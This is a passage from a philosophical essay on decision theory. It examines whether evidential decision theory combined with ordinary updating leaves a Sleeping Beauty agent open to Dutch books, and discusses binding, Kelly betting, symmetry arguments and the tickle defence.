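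DiGiovanni's point that Beauty could commit herself on Sunday resembles an earlier defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and she values each piece at its fraction of the apple. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Eve treats her choices about different pieces as independent. Taking any one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve is rational but unlucky, because people who can't bind themselves can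 be exploited in her situation.

Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Letting Eve bind herself adds an option, so it changes the decision problem, and what a theory recommends in the new problem does not excuse what it recommends in the original. Meacham accepts that a bad result should not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories do avoid this one. Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham constructs as an example, requires an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial credences and values. She needs no actual commitment or special willpower. In the three rooms, the theory recommends that Beauty refuse bet 2, as updateless decision theory does.

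Meacham's argument undermines the claim that Beauty's only misfortune is her inability to commit. It does not refute DiGiovanni, who also thinks that she chooses correctly when she can't commit. Meacham considers the natural complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected value by current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. From the other side, Hedden likewise accuses people who use Dutch books of assuming their conclusion.

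Does Beauty concede that she will be making a mistake if she wants to bind herself? She would certainly pay to do it. On Sunday, with bet 1 in hand, a commitment to refuse bet 2 turns a certain loss of 2 into an expected gain of 1, so it is worth up to 3 to her. Once she sees white or black walls, however, she would pay to get out of it. If release costs f at each waking, its value to her is

$$\tfrac23(18-2f) - \tfrac13(24+f) = 4 - \tfrac53 f,$$

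so she would pay anything up to 2.40. The commitment is therefore useful only if she can't undo it. If she expects someone to offer her a release at a low enough price, it is worth nothing to her on Sunday.

By wanting to bind herself, Beauty admits that her later choices are bad by her Sunday beliefs, but not by the beliefs she will have when she makes them. A causal decision theorist who would pay to bind herself in Newcomb's problem makes a similar distinction, but she can explain it by saying that she has since lost her influence over the box. For Beauty, the only relevant change is in her evidence, and people do not normally pay to stop themselves from acting on better evidence. She has to say that this evidence makes her better informed about the world she is in but predictably makes her choices worse on average.

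A commenter on DiGiovanni's post extended the point about commitment. An agent who expects to know more later may not want to fix a detailed plan now, but she could change herself into someone who always chooses by her present prior. If most agents did this, the commenter argued, hardly any would still update in the ordinary way, which would be strange if ordinary updating were correct. DiGiovanni did not find it strange, because those agents would be bound by their predecessors' decisions, and an agent with no such predecessor would not be.

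The commenter then asked why an adult should not act as if she had made the resolution at 15, since it may have been only by chance that she hadn't heard of the idea then. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the 15-year-old's point of view. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want to give her ten-year-old self that much power. This supports DiGiovanni's refusal to defer to an imagined past self, but it also counts against the advice to commit oneself now, because an older self may see the present one the same way.

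### Betting to make wealth grow

One might try to end the conflict between Sunday and the later wakings by changing what Beauty maximises. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) argues that writers on Sleeping Beauty wrongly assume that she should maximise her expected winnings. Suppose a gambler stakes all her wealth on each of a series of coin tosses, and each toss either increases it by 50% or reduces it by 40%. Her expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but one win and one loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she had. If she keeps playing, she will almost certainly be ruined. Abramowitz recommends the Kelly criterion, which means maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth, or equivalently the expected logarithm of wealth.

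In Abramowitz's version of the experiment, Beauty bets a fraction b of her wealth on Tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. If she wanted the highest expected wealth, she would bet everything and finish with nothing after Heads. Under the Kelly criterion, she maximises

$$\tfrac12\log(1-b) + \tfrac12 \times 2\log(1+b)$$

when she plans in advance. If she is a thirder, she maximises

$$\tfrac13\log(1-b) + \tfrac23\log(1+b)$$

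when she wakes. The second expression is two-thirds of the first, so both are highest when b is 1/3. Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not.

These results follow the pattern of the earlier ones about expected money. Abramowitz's thirder and the halfer in the proof both consider only the present bet, as a causal decision theorist does. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, so each bet contributes a separate term, as in Conitzer's additive games. If the halfer followed EDT instead, she would count both bets after Tails, and her calculation would match the one she made in advance. An evidential thirder would count the second waking twice and stake 3/5 of her wealth.

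Abramowitz requires the same offer at every waking and gives Beauty only one possible observation, so the proof does not cover the three rooms. The Kelly criterion does not help her there. Suppose that at each waking in a white or black room, she can take a bet that increases her wealth by 10% if the second coin landed Opposite and reduces it by 25% if it landed Grey. In the white room, an evidential agent calculates

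$$\tfrac13\log 0.75 + \tfrac23 \times 2\log 1.1 \approx +0.03,$$

and accepts. In advance, the policy of accepting has a value of ½ log 0.75 + ½ × 2 log 1.1, or about −0.05.

A bookie can turn this into a sure loss by offering her a bet on Sunday that raises her wealth by 30% if the coin lands Grey and lowers it by 20% if it lands Opposite. This bet passes the Kelly test because 1.3 × 0.8 is greater than 1. If she takes every bet, she finishes with 1.3 × 0.75 = 97.5% of her starting wealth after Grey, and 0.8 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 96.8% after Opposite.

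## Whether a choice made on one observation is evidence about a choice made on another

Beauty accepts the losing bets in the three rooms only because she treats her choice in the white room as evidence about her choice in the black room. If she thought the two choices were unrelated, she would refuse bet 2, as a causal decision theorist does. Someone who wants to keep both EDT and ordinary updating might therefore deny that the choices are related.

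### The argument from symmetry

Conitzer relates the two choices mainly because Beauty faces the same problem in both rooms. Swapping the words "white" and "black" in the description of the experiment would change nothing important, so it is hard to see why she would accept in one room and refuse in the other.

Conitzer compares this to watching how someone called Kim behaves. Suppose we see Kim being kind to a person who happens to be standing on her left. We become more confident that she is kind to people on her left. It would be absurd not to become more confident that she is also kind to people on her right, unless we knew of a relevant difference between the two sides. For example, she might hear badly in her right ear and find this very frustrating. Conitzer thinks we similarly need a special reason to believe that the colour of the walls affects Beauty's choice.

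Suppose a neurological examination shows, before the experiment, that Beauty uses one part of her brain to decide in white rooms and an entirely separate part in black rooms. Conitzer allows that her choice in one room might then be no evidence about her choice in the other. But if the examination instead shows that the colour of a room has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions, it would be unreasonable for her to deny that the choices are connected.

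Conitzer needs only one case in which the connection holds, because EDT is supposed to give the right answer in every decision problem and a single failure counts against it. Someone who appeals to the separate brain parts is only describing a different case, in which Beauty isn't exploited.

The choices might not be independent even if separate parts of Beauty's brain make them. Twins have separate brains, and one twin's choice can still be good evidence about the other's. If both parts of Beauty's brain apply the same rule to the same numbers, they will reach the same answer. One choice would stop being evidence about the other only if the examination showed that the two parts decide in different ways.

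### How much evidence the failure requires

An imperfect connection can be enough. Let d again be the amount by which accepting in the white room, rather than refusing, raises Beauty's probability of accepting in the black room. At the original stakes, she accepts bet 2 if d is more than 1/3.

Beauty would not have quite this much evidence if she only observed her own choices as we observe Kim's. Suppose she knows nothing about her betting habits. She believes she has the same chance of accepting in both rooms, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her probability of accepting in the black room is 2/3 if she accepts in the white room and 1/3 if she refuses, so d is exactly 1/3 and she is indifferent to bet 2. If she had already seen herself make n choices of this kind, d would be only 1/(n + 3), or about 0.08 after ten choices.

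Her choice is better evidence if she reaches it by reasoning and doesn't know in advance what she will conclude. Suppose she gives probability s to the hypothesis that her reasoning ignores the colour and therefore leads to the same choice in both rooms. If this hypothesis is false, the choices are independent. Then d equals s, and she accepts if s is greater than 1/3. The second neurological examination would make her almost certain that her reasoning ignores the colour.

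A bookie can exploit weaker evidence by changing the stakes. If she stood to lose 19 in a Grey world instead of 24, any d above 1/18 would be enough to exploit her. So someone who defends EDT by denying the connection has to argue that d is zero or very close to it.

### What makes two deciders similar

How strongly two choices are connected depends on what determines each one. Two clerks who add the same column of figures will usually get the same total, even if they have little else in common. If they each draw a picture, the pictures will probably be quite different. Similarly, small differences in memory between a person and an imperfect copy of her may affect what they draw without affecting whether they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because that decision may depend only on the payoffs and a simple rule.

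The overall resemblance between two people, or two wakings, is a poor measure of how well one choice predicts the other. A better test is whether their differences affect the reasoning behind the particular choice. Hat colour probably doesn't affect it, but a light showing one copy that the other has already chosen may well do so, because some people reason differently about a choice that is already in the past. The stakes can matter too. Two people may choose differently on a whim when nothing depends on the result, but choose alike when a lot of money is involved.

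By this test, Beauty's choices in the two rooms are closely connected if she decides by calculating expected values, since the numbers are the same in both, and less closely connected if she bets on impulse and white walls make her cautious.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is sceptical about a more ambitious use of such connections. Some people who accept EDT, or another theory on which more than causal effects matter, think they should seek a compromise among the values of everyone who decides in a similar way, however distant. DiGiovanni expects agents to be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which is a reason to doubt that a person's choices are much evidence about strangers with other aims. This doubt does not apply to Beauty's choices in the two rooms, or to the two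 Beauties who share an account, because in both cases the aims are the same.

### The tickle defence

We learn something from seeing Kim's kindness, but an old friend of hers would learn very little from it. Beauty is choosing for herself, and she should know herself at least as well as that friend knows Kim. If Beauty already knows what she is inclined to do and why, she may learn nothing new about the black room by accepting bet 2.

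Evidential decision theorists have long used a similar argument, called the tickle defence, in other problems. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates it with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, where smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers tend to have the gene, so smoking seems to be evidence of having it. But if the gene makes people smoke only by making them like cigarettes, a woman who notices that she likes them already has that evidence. Smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the gene, so EDT allows her to smoke.

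The name comes from an imagined version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has filled the opaque box. Once she has felt it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Real agents get no such signal, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires serves the same purpose. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

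Applied to the three rooms, the defence would work as follows. Let T be a complete description of Beauty's beliefs and desires, and let W and B stand for accepting in the white room and in the black room. If she knows T before she chooses, and T already contains all the evidence that W could give her about B, then

$$P(B \mid W, T) = P(B \mid T).$$

In that case d is zero and she refuses.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made the related proposal that an agent should evaluate her acts by the beliefs she expects to have once she has made up her mind. Suppose Beauty has nearly decided to accept in both rooms, and regards refusing now as a slip that she would not repeat. Accepting is worth +4, but refusing is worth ⅔ × 9 = +6, because she would still win the other bet in an Opposite world. If she has instead nearly decided to refuse, accepting is worth −2 and refusing is worth 0. Refusing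 is better by 2 in both cases, so only a decision to refuse passes this test.

The defence assumes that whatever connects the act to the other event influences the agent only through her beliefs and desires, and does not change her decision rule. It also assumes that she knows those beliefs and desires before she acts.

The second assumption has to be stronger in Beauty's case than it first appears. Her choices in the two rooms are connected because she reasons the same way in both. She can know everything that goes into that reasoning without knowing its conclusion, just as a clerk can read every figure in a column without knowing the total. Until she knows the conclusion, her choice can still give her new evidence about what she chooses in the black room.

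### Whether self-knowledge comes soon enough

Brian Skyrms showed that an agent might stop deliberating before she has learned enough about herself (Huttegger 2023 explains the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). In Skyrms's model, an agent begins with some probability of choosing each act and gradually raises the probability of the act that currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, her act provides less evidence. In Newcomb's problem, she may become almost certain that she will take one box and then get stuck, because the remaining evidence that one-boxing provides about the million is worth exactly as much as the extra thousand.

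Beauty can get stuck too. Let p be her current probability of accepting, and suppose d = 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when she is completely undecided and 0 when she is certain. Accepting looks better whenever d is above 1/3, so p rises if it is between about 0.09 and 0.91 and falls outside that range. If she starts undecided, p settles at about 0.91. She becomes certain that she will refuse only if p starts below about 0.09.

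Huttegger replies that the agent has no good reason to stop at 91%. As long as her act is still evidence about something else, she may have more to learn about herself, even if both acts currently have the same value. In Huttegger's model she keeps learning and the evidence keeps fading, so in Newcomb's problem she always ends up taking both boxes. If d falls below 1/3 and stays there, Beauty will move towards refusing, even if the evidence never disappears completely.

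This method does not make EDT agree with CDT in every problem. Khan applies it to a case in which a woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements reliably, is waiting in whichever city he expects her to choose. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't deliberate further stays, to avoid that loss. A causal decision theorist finds either choice worse than the alternative as soon as she settles on it, though on some versions of CDT she flees with probability 0.474. Khan shows that a deliberating evidential agent's choice depends on exactly how the evidence fades. These details make no difference in Newcomb's problem, and they should make none to Beauty, because once the evidence has faded, refusing is better by 2 whatever she does in the black room.

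A more serious limitation is that some agents never acquire the necessary self-knowledge. Huttegger's argument applies to agents who act "with integrity", meaning their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they consider correct. If Beauty suspects that something else influences her, or that a predictor understands her decisions better than she does, her act may remain evidence however long she deliberates. David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a theory of choice should also guide people who are only partly rational.

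Huttegger answers that every normative theory idealises. Causal decision theorists must weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, which may also be too difficult for real people. This reply is reasonable if we compare the best version of each theory. However, Conitzer can make his case without an ideal agent. He only has to add that Beauty can't foresee where her reasoning will lead, as people often can't. A causal decision theorist with the same limitation still refuses bet 2, so only the evidential one needs self-knowledge to avoid the loss.

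*Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents an extreme case of such ignorance. Half of a group of robots like smoking, and a hunter destroys all of these, whether they smoke or not. To a robot that likes smoking, smoking is worth 10 and being destroyed is worth −100. Each robot uses its desires when it calculates what to do, but the part that forms its beliefs has no access to them. If the robots follow EDT, those that like smoking hardly ever smoke, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter is coming for them. They smoke about one and a half times as often as the other robots, which smoke only by accident. A robot that likes smoking and follows CDT would smoke and be 10 better off.

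The post describes this as a bad way to design an agent but a plausible model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values. One commenter changed the payoffs so that a causal robot passes up a gain of 10 that an evidential robot gets. Another thought the causal robot's caution was correct given what it knew. The example therefore shows that the tickle defence can fail, but not that CDT always handles this kind of ignorance better.

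*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that an evidential homeowner who receives the predictor's letter about termites pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she is going to pay. The terms of the letter make paying a sign that she has no termites, and her self-knowledge doesn't change this. She refuses only if she is already certain that she won't pay. So the tickle defence cannot keep evidential agents from making some choices they would have rejected in advance.

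Frank Ramsey held the more radical view that a person's present choice is never evidence, for her, about the past. Beauty would still lose if she adopted this view. When she sees white walls, the black room is in the past only if the world is BO. In WO it is still to come, so her choice can still be evidence about it. She would count one bet in BO and two in WO, and value accepting at ⅓ × 9 + ⅓ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +1. The same reasoning applies in the black room, so she would accept every bet and lose 2.

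### What the tickle defence gives up

Where the tickle defence works, it may remove too much evidence. In the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty has the same beliefs and desires on both days. If knowing them means her choice is no evidence about a black room, then her choice should also be no evidence about another waking that looks exactly like this one. An evidential halfer would then consider Hitchcock's tickets fair, as a causal halfer does, and would again be open to his Dutch book.

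She could avoid it by becoming a thirder, but she would then make the same choices as a causal thirder, including confessing against her twin and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who prefers EDT because it recommends cooperation and one-boxing cannot use the tickle defence in the three rooms without explaining why it doesn't apply to the twin case and Newcomb's problem.

One possible explanation is that an exact copy would repeat even a slip. If a deterministic program runs twice on identical inputs, it must produce the same output, however much it knows about itself. This gives the program a reason to treat indistinguishable points differently from points where its inputs differ. The argument is less convincing for a human. Beauty's two wakings may feel the same to her even though her brain is in slightly different states, so she could make a slip on one day and not on the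 other.

### Counting evidence only between indistinguishable points

Beauty could also adopt a rule that her choice is evidence about her choices at other wakings only if those wakings look the same as this one. Conitzer agrees that this rule blocks his Dutch book, because an evidential halfer who followed it would accept the same bets as a causal thirder.

Conitzer nevertheless finds the rule highly unappealing, because it requires her to ignore evidence that she plainly has. It also gives great importance to trivial differences. Suppose someone repaints one of two identical rooms in a shade that she can only just tell apart from the original. Her choice in one room was nearly conclusive evidence about her choice in the other before the repainting, but under the rule it is no evidence at all afterwards. Similarly, twins who cooperate when their shoes match would have to stop cooperating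 if one of them changed into shoes of a different colour.

The rule can also prevent useful coordination. Suppose Beauty wakes once in a green room and once in a yellow room, in an order decided by a coin, and presses left or right each time. She gets 1 if she presses left in both rooms, 2 if she presses right in both, and nothing otherwise. If she takes her choice in one room as a reliable sign of her choice in the other, she expects 2 from pressing right and 1 from pressing left, so she presses right, which is also the best policy in advance. Both rooms occur in every world, so seeing green walls does not rule out any world in which she sees yellow ones.

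Under the restricted rule, she presses right only if her credence that she presses right in the other room is already above 1/3. Otherwise she keeps pressing left, as the forgetful player did with the same payoffs, and keeps getting 1 when she could have had 2.

Imperfect evidence would be enough to prevent this. Even if she starts almost certain that she presses left in both rooms, pressing right is worth about 2d and pressing left about 1, so she switches to pressing right whenever d is above 1/2.

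However, evidence that she makes the same choice in both rooms does not always lead her to the best policy. Suppose she would get 3 for pressing left in the green room and right in the yellow one. If she is sure that she presses the same button in both, she will never consider this policy. To find it, she has to compare whole policies, as in the later version of updateless decision theory.

A narrower restriction would avoid the loss in the three rooms and still let her coordinate in the green and yellow ones. She could count evidence about a differently coloured room only if every world that contains that room also contains what she sees now. The green and yellow rooms pass this test, but the black room fails it because of BG. However, this rule would let trivial possibilities change her choice. Suppose there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that she woke in only one of the two coloured rooms,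 chosen at random, and that pressing right would then cost her a penny. She would have to ignore the connection between the rooms, and might again settle for 1 instead of 2. To avoid this, she would have to weigh the penny by its prior probability, including in the world her observation has ruled out. She would then be judging her options by their ex ante value.
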